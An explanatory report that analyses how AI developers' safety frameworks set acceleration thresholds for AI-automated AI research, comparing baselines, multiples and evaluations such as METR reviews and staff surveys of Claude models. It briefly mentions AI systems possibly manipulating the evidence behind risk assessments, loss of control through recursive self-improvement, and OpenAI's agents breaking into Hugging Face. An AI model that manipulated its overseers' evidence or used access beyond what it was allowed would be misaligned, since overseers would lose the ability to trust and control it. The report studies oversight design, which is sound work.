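# Fixed historical baselines and previous-model comparisons in thresholds for AI research acceleration

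## What an acceleration threshold measures, and against what

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, what level of each ability would call for stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of them contained capability thresholds, which are levels of an ability that trigger new protections. These protections usually include tighter security around a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could copy and run them.

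Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. Such frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act have since built on them.

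The most common thresholds concern biological weapons and cyberattacks. Several frameworks also set a threshold for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research.

### AI research as a feedback loop

Building a new model takes people who propose ideas, write code, prepare training data, run experiments on expensive chips and interpret the results. Automating AI research means handing those tasks to AI. The degree of automation ranges from an assistant that writes code on request to a system that runs whole projects without human direction. Developers are deliberately pursuing the latter. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher under the company's first goal, together with finding ways to keep people in the loop.

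A better AI model speeds up research, which produces the next model sooner, and that model speeds up research again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raises the broadest concern, that acceleration in AI research alone could make every other threat on its list, including weapons, develop very quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that new capabilities and risks, including loss of control of the system, might appear faster than the company's present methods can find and reduce them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds that anyone who stole a model that could automate AI research, and who had enough computing power, could build far stronger ones. Anthropic also notes that once AI does much of the research, it may also do much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, so the people judging the risk would have to ask whether AI systems had manipulated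 the evidence.

It is an open question whether the loop would produce runaway acceleration. If each advance is harder to find than the last, extra research effort may only maintain the old pace. Developers still take the possibility seriously. OpenAI has cited its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the rapid rise of machine intelligence, including potential "recursive self-improvement" (AI repeatedly improving its successors), calls for "extreme caution".

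An acceleration threshold is a level of AI-driven speedup or automation of AI research at which a developer says stronger safeguards are due. At the higher of its two levels, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google recommends much stricter security for the model's weights. Anthropic plans, among other things, to log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for threats. However, it now says it cannot commit to the most ambitious measures unless the rest of the industry adopts them too.

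Anthropic has already declared its threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of November 10, 2026 in which the company bases that finding on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published test results for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed an "early warning threshold". Informed people can evidently disagree about where a threshold falls, and much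 of that disagreement can come from how the threshold is constructed.

### Quantity, baseline and multiple

Any acceleration threshold breaks down into a quantity, a baseline to measure it against, and a multiple or gap that counts as crossing.

An acceleration threshold can measure effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms and training methods. If a developer triples its training compute in a year while its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. A threshold can also measure capability, usually with a score that combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests). It can measure staff output too, usually as productivity uplift, which is how many times as much work a researcher does with AI as without it. OpenAI's upper threshold uses the calendar time the company takes to get from one generation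 of models to the next.

These quantities do not convert into one another at any known rate. If AI lets every engineer write code twice as fast, but training runs take as long as before and the company has the same number of chips, the next model will not arrive in half the time. Anthropic notes in a footnote to its policy that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A developer whose staff report a large productivity gain may therefore be well short of a threshold based on progress.

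The multiple is also easy to misread, because AI progress compounds. In Anthropic's policy, "double the rate of progress" means two years' worth of progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows 9 times a year, at double the rate it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. Growth of 18 times a year, which a casual reader might expect, is only about 1.3 times the normal rate (log 18 divided by log 9).

People disagree about how high to set the multiple. OpenAI's upper threshold is five times the pace of 2024, and Anthropic's is double its baseline. A forum critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the fivefold threshold comes too late because about three years of progress would accumulate before anyone had to act. That figure depends on how long the faster pace must last, which OpenAI's framework gives only as "several months". Seven months at five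 times the 2024 pace would produce 35 months of progress at the 2024 pace, while three months would produce only 15. The two companies' multiples are also hard to compare directly, because OpenAI measures the time between model generations and Anthropic measures gains in overall capability.

### Four baselines

The part that gets the least attention is the baseline. Developers use four kinds.

The most straightforward reference is the pace of AI progress over a past period, such as 2024 or the years 2018 to 2024. The comparison measures how much faster AI is progressing now. The reference pace stays the same from one release to the next, so it is a fixed baseline.

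A human researcher's work is a suitable baseline when the question is whether AI could do the work of a research engineer, a team or the entire research staff at a comparable cost. This baseline is fixed only if it has a date. Researchers in 2026 work with AI, and if "a researcher" means a person with this year's tools, the bar rises as the tools improve. OpenAI addresses this in its lower threshold by comparing a model's effect with its researchers' 2024 baseline.

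The no-AI baseline is an estimate of how fast research would go today if researchers had no AI help. It comes closest to isolating what AI contributes, because both sides of the comparison have the same people and chips. Nobody can observe that speed at a company where everyone uses AI, so any error in the estimate carries over into the judgment of whether the threshold has been crossed.

Finally, an assessor can compare a new model with the last assessed model, the most recent one to have had a full risk assessment (which may be older than the last one released). This is often the easiest comparison, since the developer has both models and can give them the same tests. But the baseline moves forward with every assessment, so what counts as normal can gradually shift (baseline drift), and a large total change can build up without anyone flagging it.

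With the same data and the same multiple, the choice of baseline can determine whether a developer has reached a threshold. Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, by 16 points in the year leading up to the last assessed model, and by 20 points in the year since. Suppose also that the developer's staff believe the index would have risen by 8 points this year without AI. Under a rule that treats acceleration as dangerous at "twice the baseline", the developer has just reached the threshold if the baseline is the 2018–2024 pace, because progress is 2 times as fast. Compared with the no-AI pace, progress is 2.5 times as fast, well over the threshold. Compared with the pace leading up to the last assessed model, it is only 1.25 times as fast, so the rule requires no action.

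A more troublesome difference between the past pace and the no-AI pace arises if progress has held steady for years only because AI now makes up for ideas that have become harder to find. Research is then no faster than before, but much faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic considered this case when it revised its policy in July 2026 and decided that it would not count as crossing the threshold, reasoning that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect a runaway one. That decision is defensible if the danger is the speed of change, but less reassuring if the danger is how far research has come to depend on AI.

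The same frameworks commonly fix a baseline at a date for other risks. OpenAI judges whether a model helps novices make biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares misuse risks with a world without generative AI. According to METR, Amazon instead compares its models' help with weapons against publicly available research and tools. That baseline changes over time, so if public tools come to include capable AI models, a new model that gives a great deal of help could appear to add little.

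### Deciding when to look again, and deciding when to act

Evaluators may compare a new model with a baseline to answer either of two questions, and a baseline that works well for one can work badly for the other.

Sometimes the aim is only to decide whether a model needs a new assessment. Thorough assessments are slow, and Anthropic found in its early years that a three-month schedule led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. In 2024 it changed the interval to six months or a fourfold increase in effective compute. Developers therefore want a quick way to identify the models that need a full assessment, and they can do this by comparing each new model with the last one assessed. If the two barely differ, the old conclusions probably still hold.

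Google reassesses an updated model if it shows meaningful new capabilities or material gains over the last fully assessed version, and if those gains could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Anthropic publishes a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, and it has a similar rule for models it uses only internally. It also issues a general Risk Report every three to six months regardless of the results of these comparisons, so a series of small changes still gets reviewed.

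Whether AI research has reached the danger level is a separate decision, and the distance from the last model is mostly irrelevant to it. If a company's oversight fails at a certain pace of progress, it fails at that pace whether the latest step was large or small. The baseline has to relate to the reason for concern, either how fast new risks arrive compared with the pace the safeguards can handle, or how much of the research still involves people. Google links the two decisions with "alert thresholds", which it sets below the danger level so that they go off before the next full assessment would otherwise take place.

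The consequences of error also differ. A needless reassessment wastes some staff time, whereas a missed danger level leaves a powerful model under safeguards meant for a weaker one. It is risky to treat an answer about whether a model needs reassessment as an answer about whether it has reached the danger level. "No significant change since the last model" is a fair reason to keep the last verdict if that model was far below the threshold, but if it was close, a small change can be enough to cross it.

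### Which baselines developers use

| Developer | Framework and latest known version, early December 2026 | Baseline for the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Past period; no-AI pace; human researchers |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Past period; human researchers |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Past period; human researchers |
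| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (as of December 2025) | Human researchers |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework (as of December 2025) | Human researchers |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy (as of December 2025) | Past period, by implication; human researchers |

The entries for Microsoft, Amazon and Magic (a smaller developer of coding models) come from METR's survey and may have changed during 2026. OpenAI's entry is the least settled of the other three. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was redrafting its framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to a new model, and no published replacement is known. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for the company's legal duties, leaves the older framework in place. Its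 levels for loss of control compare models with human experts and do not include a measure of acceleration.

Several of these thresholds do not fully specify the baseline or the size of the speedup. Google compares progress with "historical rates" without saying which years, and requires it to be "substantially accelerating" without giving a multiple. Magic refers to a "dramatic acceleration" and only implies that the comparison is with the past. Only Anthropic and OpenAI quantify the speedup.

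No developer in the table defines its danger level by comparison with its last assessed model. Anthropic and Google use that comparison in their rules for reassessment, where it can determine whether anyone checks a new model against the danger level.

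## Using a past period of AI progress as the baseline

Among developers that compare AI progress with its past pace, Anthropic has defined its baseline most precisely. In October 2024, the company specified the years, the quantity to measure and the multiple, and estimated how much growth would meet the threshold.

### Two years of progress in one

Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic would consider the threshold reached if a model could cause "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. The company defined this as the effective compute of the world's most capable model growing as much in one year as it did in two years, on average, between early 2018 and early 2024.

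Anthropic estimated the average by multiplying three factors. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms had the same effect as increasing that computing power another 2.8-fold each year. Post-training enhancements (improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompting and software that lets a model use tools) contributed another factor of 3.

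4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year

Two years at that pace give 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to "~1000x".

The third factor is less reliable than the first two. Anthropic took those two from published research but labelled the third an "informal estimate". In the same policy, it set how often to reassess its models by counting post-training improvements in months, because it had no metric for their effect. This factor accounts for nearly a third of the baseline's progress on a logarithmic scale. Without it, the baseline would be about 12 times a year and the threshold about 140 times.

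The algorithm factor is uncertain too. Growth of 2.8 times a year means efficiency doubles about every eight months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, has estimated with 95% confidence that the doubling time for pre-training (the main training run) is between 4.5 and 14.3 months. That range corresponds to growth of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, which puts the threshold between about 500 times and about 6,400 times.

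An assessor can limit the effect of estimation errors by using the same method for past and present progress. If the method overstates post-training gains in both periods, much of the error cancels in the comparison, but not if the assessor treats 1,000 as a fixed target and recalculates only the current year. Anthropic's wording supports recalculating both periods, because the rule is two years of progress and 1,000 is only a rough estimate of that amount.

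The policy also applied to growth that Anthropic had "observed or projected", so the company could act on a forecast before the year was over. Because the policy followed the world's most capable model, a competitor's breakthrough could put Anthropic over its own threshold, and a speedup inside Anthropic might not count if another company still had the best model.

In March 2025 Anthropic made acceleration a separate threshold from the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work. It kept the same baseline years and arithmetic, but raised the minimum security requirement to protection against theft by state-level attackers. It has since changed the wording again.

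### One fifth of the time

OpenAI calls its upper threshold for self-improvement Critical. A model reaches it by causing a "generational model improvement" in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of moving from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

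OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator because it shows up only after progress has accelerated. OpenAI also uses a leading indicator, under which a model reaches Critical as soon as it amounts to a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI has promised to halt development if either indicator is met.

Measuring a speedup in weeks requires deciding what counts as equivalent progress. If OpenAI began releasing smaller updates every four weeks, it would not have sped up fivefold. The framework also doesn't specify whether to count from the previous model's release or from the start of work on its successor. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly argues that OpenAI has no operational definition of a generational improvement and no way to establish equivalence between releases. It also objects that OpenAI makes this judgment itself. In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI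 named external evaluators for every tracked category except self-improvement.

The critique's estimate that the lagging indicator comes about three years of progress too late is based on reading "several months" as six. Six months at five times the 2024 pace would produce two and a half years of progress, so "three years" is slightly too high on that assumption alone.

However, the calculation also assumes that the pace jumps from normal to fivefold overnight. If it instead climbs steadily over the six months before, it averages three times the 2024 pace during the climb, which adds 18 months of progress and brings the total to 48. Twelve of those months would have happened anyway at the 2024 pace, so the excess is three years. The critique's figure is therefore reasonable if the faster pace has to last six months. At OpenAI's four weeks per generation, six months would contain six or seven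 steps as large as the one from o1 to o3.

There is still a good case for a demanding test, because a halt has serious downsides and a single fast release could be a fluke. Requiring a sustained pace also helps distinguish a lasting change in how research works from one project that happened to go well.

Measurement error is another reason to set a high multiple. Suppose an assessor estimates both the 2024 pace and the current pace with as much uncertainty as Epoch AI reports, and that the two errors are independent. A measured twofold speedup would then have a 95% range of about 0.9 to 4.5, which includes no speedup, while a measured fivefold speedup would have a range of about 2.2 to 11. The assessor could be confident that the pace had changed only in the second case. This rough calculation is more favorable to OpenAI than the critique, which cites Epoch AI's wide range to suggest that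 even a fivefold speedup might fall within the uncertainty. Real uncertainty is probably larger than the calculation assumes, since much recent progress comes from post-training, which is harder to measure.

OpenAI also has safeguards besides the Critical level. It set a lower level, High, so that it would already have made progress on safety and security before models reached Critical. Concerns about other risks can also interrupt its work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

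These arguments support the high multiple more than the wait. At five times the 2024 pace, each week spent confirming the acceleration allows another five weeks' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI's stated reason for the threshold is that its oversight might fail at such a pace, so it would be confirming the acceleration while its oversight might already be failing. OpenAI could keep the fivefold multiple and act on a projection, as Anthropic's 2024 wording allowed, or pause provisionally after the first four-week generation.

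The critique proposes dropping the past pace of progress as the baseline. Instead, OpenAI would halt when METR's "time horizon" for a model passed two months, and an independent body would make that decision. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The author chose two months as a rough estimate of how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference, and admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

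A fixed level of ability is simpler than a rate, and it cannot drift. But it requires evaluators to test models on tasks that take people months. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### History without dates

A model reaches Google DeepMind's acceleration level when it has been used to speed up AI development and, as a result, progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company doesn't specify which years to use as the baseline or what multiple of the earlier rate counts as substantial. The level is therefore reached only after progress has accelerated, although the company's alert thresholds should give some warning.

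Google may use its own research progress as evidence, in addition to testing models. With weapons risks, outsiders might work harder than a developer's own testers to draw out a model's abilities. But Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so the pace of its own research is a reasonable guide to what its models can achieve in that field.

The missing dates are a bigger problem than the missing multiple, because without dates the speedup depends on when someone calculates it and which years they count as history. If only the multiple were missing, people could agree that progress was 1.5 times as fast as the baseline and disagree only about whether that is "substantial".

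Suppose progress speeds up by a quarter every year. After four years it is 2.4 times as fast as in the starting year, and after five years it is 3 times as fast. But if the assessor interprets "historical rates" as the average of the previous three years, the ratio stays at about 1.5 once the acceleration has lasted a few years, because each year's speedup becomes part of the baseline for the next. Progress would never reach a threshold of two times the historical rate, however fast research became.

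Fixed dates keep the baseline from rising as AI progress speeds up. A speedup in 2027 can't change how fast AI progressed in 2024, so small gains keep adding up against the same reference. Choosing the years in advance also stops a developer from looking at the results and then picking a period that makes them seem unremarkable.

Google's looser wording has the advantage of letting its assessors choose the period with the best data and replace a measure that no longer works. The company also says it expects its levels to evolve. A careful assessor would use years before AI contributed much to research, but the wording does not require this, and outsiders cannot check whether Google has done it.

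### Which years, and whose progress

A fixed period guards against drift, but the choice of period can matter as much as the multiple. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, contrasts an older trend, in which time horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months), with a newer one, in which they grew about 10-fold a year.

Doubling the pace of the older trend means growing about 11-fold a year (3.3 × 3.3), which the newer trend has almost reached. Doubling the pace of the newer trend means growing 100-fold a year. Two developers could therefore use the same data and the same multiple, but the one using the older trend as its baseline would be close to its threshold while the other would be far from it.

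A long period such as 2018 to 2024 averages out unusually fast and slow years, and most of it came before AI could do much research. A single year such as 2024 reflects methods closer to today's but is more affected by chance. In its original study, METR noticed signs of faster growth in 2024, but it had only six data points for that estimate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses a later period as its baseline. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. This does not directly show whether progress is twice as fast as in 2018–2024. If capabilities in general sped up as time horizons did, the later period already includes some acceleration, and the current rate would be more than twice that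 of 2018–2024.

The choice of models also affects the baseline. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate was 1.9 times for Anthropic's models and 1.4 times for models from all developers. A threshold therefore needs to specify whose past progress counts and over what period.

### Chips, staff and AI's contribution

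Compute growth accounts for about 40% of the progress in Anthropic's 2018–2024 baseline, measured on a logarithmic scale. Training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, or about 5,500-fold over the six years. Continuing at that rate for another six years would require another 5,500-fold increase, and developers may run short of money, electricity or chips before then.

If compute growth slows, the baseline becomes too demanding. Suppose training compute only doubles each year, while algorithms and post-training improve as before. Effective compute would then grow by 2 × 2.8 × 3, or about 17 times a year, which is 0.8 times the 2018–2024 pace. If AI doubled this slower pace, effective compute would grow about 280 times a year. That is only 1.6 times the 2018–2024 pace, so AI could double the speed of research without crossing the threshold.

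The opposite problem is that progress could speed up for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. A developer might hire more researchers, buy far more chips or have a good idea. Anthropic's 2024 policy described a model that could "cause" acceleration, but its specific test measured only total growth.

This worry is exaggerated for chips alone. If algorithms and post-training kept improving at their usual pace, training compute would have to grow nearly 150-fold in a year to cross Anthropic's threshold. A moderate increase in compute growth can still reduce how much AI has to contribute. If compute grew at its usual rate of 4.2 times a year, algorithms and post-training would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast as normal to cross the threshold. If compute grew tenfold, 2.3 times as fast would be enough.

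A change of method can have a much larger effect. The time-horizon post predicted that the newer trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) made up a sizeable share of compute spending. On that view, developers were getting a temporary boost from shifting compute to a productive new method. That boost alone would have brought progress close to double the older trend, with little or no help from AI.

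METR's findings at Anthropic also suggest a mixture of causes. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the evaluators tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in autumn 2026 to AI, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

This kind of false alarm matters little if the concern is that new risks will outpace safeguards, but it is a serious problem if the concern is a feedback loop. OpenAI and Google both require the model to have caused the acceleration. In principle, this excludes acceleration caused by a hiring spree, but their assessors must still estimate what would have happened without AI, which is difficult.

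### When the original measure stops working

A past baseline is useful only while people can measure current progress the same way. Effective compute has always been hard to measure, and the most important details are commercial secrets. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that METR could not publish Anthropic's assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. Outsiders therefore lack one of the main figures needed to apply Anthropic's 2024 formula to the company.

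Benchmarks also become less useful once models solve nearly every task, because a better model can then hardly raise the score, and progress appears to slow even if it is accelerating. Evaluators then have to add harder tasks, which older models may never have attempted. To keep the old baseline, they need to run the older models on the new tasks or find enough overlap between the old and new tests to put both on one scale. Capability indexes, which combine many benchmarks, are one attempt to do this.

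OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that might last longer. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI also reports a steep acceleration in 2026.

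Perplexity is attractive for a dated baseline because OpenAI can score old and new models on its current dataset, instead of relying on a test that suited the models of 2023 but is too easy now. Perplexity also reflects better algorithms, which a simple count of computing power would miss. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right metric but preferred it to compute for this reason.

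However, the proposal would measure the perplexity of a model's base version, before post-training, and OpenAI acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step does not lower its perplexity. The measure would therefore leave out most of what Anthropic counted as its third factor, which is a serious gap. It might also miss much of the improvement between the reasoning models o1 and o3, OpenAI's own example of a generation.

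It is also unclear what "twice as fast" would mean on this scale. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Another fall of the same size, from 0.76 to 0.68, would take models through the range where Pachocki expects more transformative abilities. A developer would have to decide whether the two falls represent equal progress before using perplexity in an acceleration threshold.

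## Using a human researcher's work as the baseline

Several developers ask whether AI could do the work of their own researchers, because most people can picture a junior researcher's job more easily than they can tell what a fall of 0.08 in log-perplexity means for an AI company. The question bears directly on the feedback loop, because a company that can replace its researchers with AI can expand its research by running more copies of a model, as long as it has enough chips. But a researcher's job is a less stable baseline than it seems, and AI is one of the main reasons the job is changing.

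### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

| Policy | Human yardstick | What the model must do | Cost limit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 and March 2025 | An entry-level researcher who works remotely | Fully automate the job | None | None |
| OpenAI, High level | A mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Have an equivalent impact | None | 2024 |
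| Google | Any team of Google researchers working to improve AI | Fully automate the work | About the same as the team | None |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | All its research scientists and research engineers | Substitute for them | "Competitive" | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All its research scientists and research engineers | Substitute for them | Up to five times the staff's cost | None |

Anthropic's original baseline was the lowest. "Remote" limited the job to work that can be done entirely at a computer, and an entry-level researcher does not set the company's research direction. Anthropic later dropped this threshold and now uses its entire research staff as the baseline, including the people who decide what to work on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses "large, top-tier teams of human researchers" as the baseline in its recommendations to the whole industry. Those recommendations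 also cover fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, where fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries.

Google's baseline falls somewhere in between. A team is harder to replace than its most junior member, because someone has to divide up the work and notice when a line of research isn't working. However, "any team" could mean the team that is easiest to automate or every team. AI might replace a team that cleans training data years before it could replace one that invents training methods.

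A threshold that allows AI to cost more than the researchers it replaces is more cautious because it applies earlier. Suppose AI could already replace a company's research staff at five times the cost, and that the price of that ability falls threefold each year. A rule that requires equal cost would not apply for about another year and a half (log 5 divided by log 3), even though the company could replace its staff today if it were willing to pay more. Anthropic's July wording would apply immediately.

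Only OpenAI's wording has a date, probably because only OpenAI measures how much AI adds to people's work, which requires an earlier point to compare with. Job descriptions change over time, but this is easy to forget when writing a rule about replacing people, because such a rule seems to need only a job description.

The 2024 date applies to the researchers who receive the help, but OpenAI does not specify whether the imaginary assistant also comes from 2024. A mid-career engineer who directs a dozen AI agents in 2026 can do far more than the same engineer could in 2024, so using an assistant from 2026 would make the threshold much higher. Researchers who joined after 2024 have no 2024 baseline at the company. Researchers already had chatbots and coding assistants in 2024, so the comparison leaves out whatever those tools contributed.

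### How an undated job drifts

When AI takes over part of a job, people spend more of their time on the parts it can't do, and those parts soon become the job. If a threshold refers to "a researcher" without giving a date, assessors will naturally compare the model with current researchers. Those researchers mostly do what earlier models could not, so each new model faces a harder test than the last.

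Consider an invented example, in which a junior researcher works 40 hours a week in both 2024 and 2026.

| Task | Hours in 2024 | Hours in 2026 | Can a 2026 model do it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 16 | 3 | Yes |
| Running and watching experiments | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Analysing results and making charts | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Reading and summarising papers | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Checking work, including AI's work | 2 | 14 | No |
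| Choosing what to try next | 2 | 9 | No |
| Agreeing priorities with colleagues | 2 | 8 | No |

The same model can do 34 of the 40 hours of work in the 2024 job, or 85%, but only 9 hours of the work in the 2026 job, or about 23%.

If the next model also learns to check work reliably, it can do 90% of the 2024 job and 58% of the 2026 job. But the researcher soon hands over the checking and spends those hours choosing experiments and agreeing priorities, so the model's share of the current job drops again. If the threshold doesn't specify which year's job it means, a model fully automates the job only when people have nothing left to contribute. That may be a suitable point for a company's last threshold, but it is far too late for an early warning.

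An assessor who wants to know whether the company could manage without its researchers should use their current job as the baseline. AI agents produce a great deal of work for someone to check, so a model that can do only the 2024 tasks could not run a 2026 laboratory alone. The 2024 task list is better for measuring how much of the research AI has already taken over, a gradual change that is the easiest to miss.

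A developer could keep both measures by writing down what its researchers do on a given date and checking each later model against that list. The list would become harder to use over time, because newer staff would never have done the old job and longer-serving staff would have to judge from memory.

### Sixteen members of staff and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, still used an entry-level researcher as a point of comparison, although Anthropic had by then removed the entry-level threshold from its policy. The comparison can rule out that a model could replace the whole research staff, since a model that can't do the most junior job can't replace everyone. If a model can do the junior job, though, the comparison gives little idea of how far it is from replacing the rest of the staff.

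The report focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Most of the automated tests were no longer informative. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal machine-learning set. On another set, which imitated Anthropic's own research, it scored 0.613. Anthropic could have ruled out equivalence with an entry-level researcher if the model had scored below 0.6, a threshold the suite's designer had chosen by judgment. There was more room for improvement on a set of 45 difficult software problems, of which the model solved about 21.

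The remaining evidence was a survey. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months if the company improved its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model take actions and keep track of a long task). According to Anthropic, none of them thought so. Staff reported that the model couldn't manage an ambiguous, week-long task by itself and had too little information about the company to weigh priorities. They also said it lacked taste, or a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and had trouble revising a plan in light of new information.

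Only a demanding employer would expect all of this from someone in a first research job, and Anthropic may be one. But these are also the skills a researcher still needs when a model writes most of the code, so the staff may have been comparing Opus 4.6 with a harder job than the one Anthropic had in mind in 2024.

The choice of respondents also affects the result. The staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic noted that these estimates were lower than in earlier surveys, which had concentrated on heavy users. This time it deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles. That probably made the sample more representative, but it also means that the estimates may have fallen because the respondents changed, not because of the model.

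METR reviewed this part of the report in May 2026 and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse response options. With a single cutoff at 50%, someone who puts the chance at 45% gives the same answer as someone who puts it at 1%. METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to this kind of question.

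The sample size is a serious limitation by itself. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random, a unanimous "no" would be compatible with up to 17% of its technical staff disagreeing (at 95% confidence). METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. If that happened on the question about replacement, the true result was none out of 15, which raises the upper limit only to 18%. The error is still not a good sign in a survey that the argument relied on so heavily.

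METR's more fundamental objection was that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In the invented example above, the 2026 model leaves people only 6 of the 40 hours in the 2024 job. The model wouldn't replace the researcher, but if it did its share almost instantly, the researcher could do up to 6.7 weeks' worth of 2024 work in one week (40 divided by 6). Waiting for experiments would reduce that gain, perhaps by a lot. A survey only about replacement would miss whatever gain was left.

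METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. More evidence had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in the important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. This evidence supports Anthropic's verdict but not its method, because a developer has to reach a verdict by the time of release, before it can know what the public will find.

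Anthropic responded by preparing changes to the report. METR wrote an updated review to cover the changes it expected, but advised readers to refer to its original review, which covered the report as METR first received it. METR also recommended a larger survey with more precise response options, and other evidence that could give earlier warning.

### Tests that Claude Mythos Preview had outgrown

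Before METR published its review, Anthropic had used a similar survey for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available to a limited group of partners in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes a survey of 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought there was a 50% chance it could do so after three months of work on its scaffolding.

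Nobody had given a comparable answer in the survey two months earlier, but the groups are too small to show that opinion had shifted. If four of the 34 people across both surveys would have answered "yes" in either one, all four would fall in the second group by chance about 7% of the time. Anthropic had not specified how many "yes" answers would change its verdict.

At the previous release, the numbers fell after Anthropic discussed the question with respondents. Anthropic suspected that the same would happen this time, but it did not hold those discussions. Follow-up conversations can clear up misunderstandings, for example about how independent an entry-level researcher must be. But if assessors question only the people who answered "yes", they will not catch anyone who answered "no" by mistake.

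Meanwhile, the automated tests had become even less useful. Anthropic had estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach certain scores on them, which makes the tests a fixed baseline drawn from human work.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program that runs on AI chips | 252× | 190× | 399× | 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours |
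| Forecasting a time series (error, so lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up language-model training | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | Above 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot by reinforcement learning | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | Above 12 = 4 hours |
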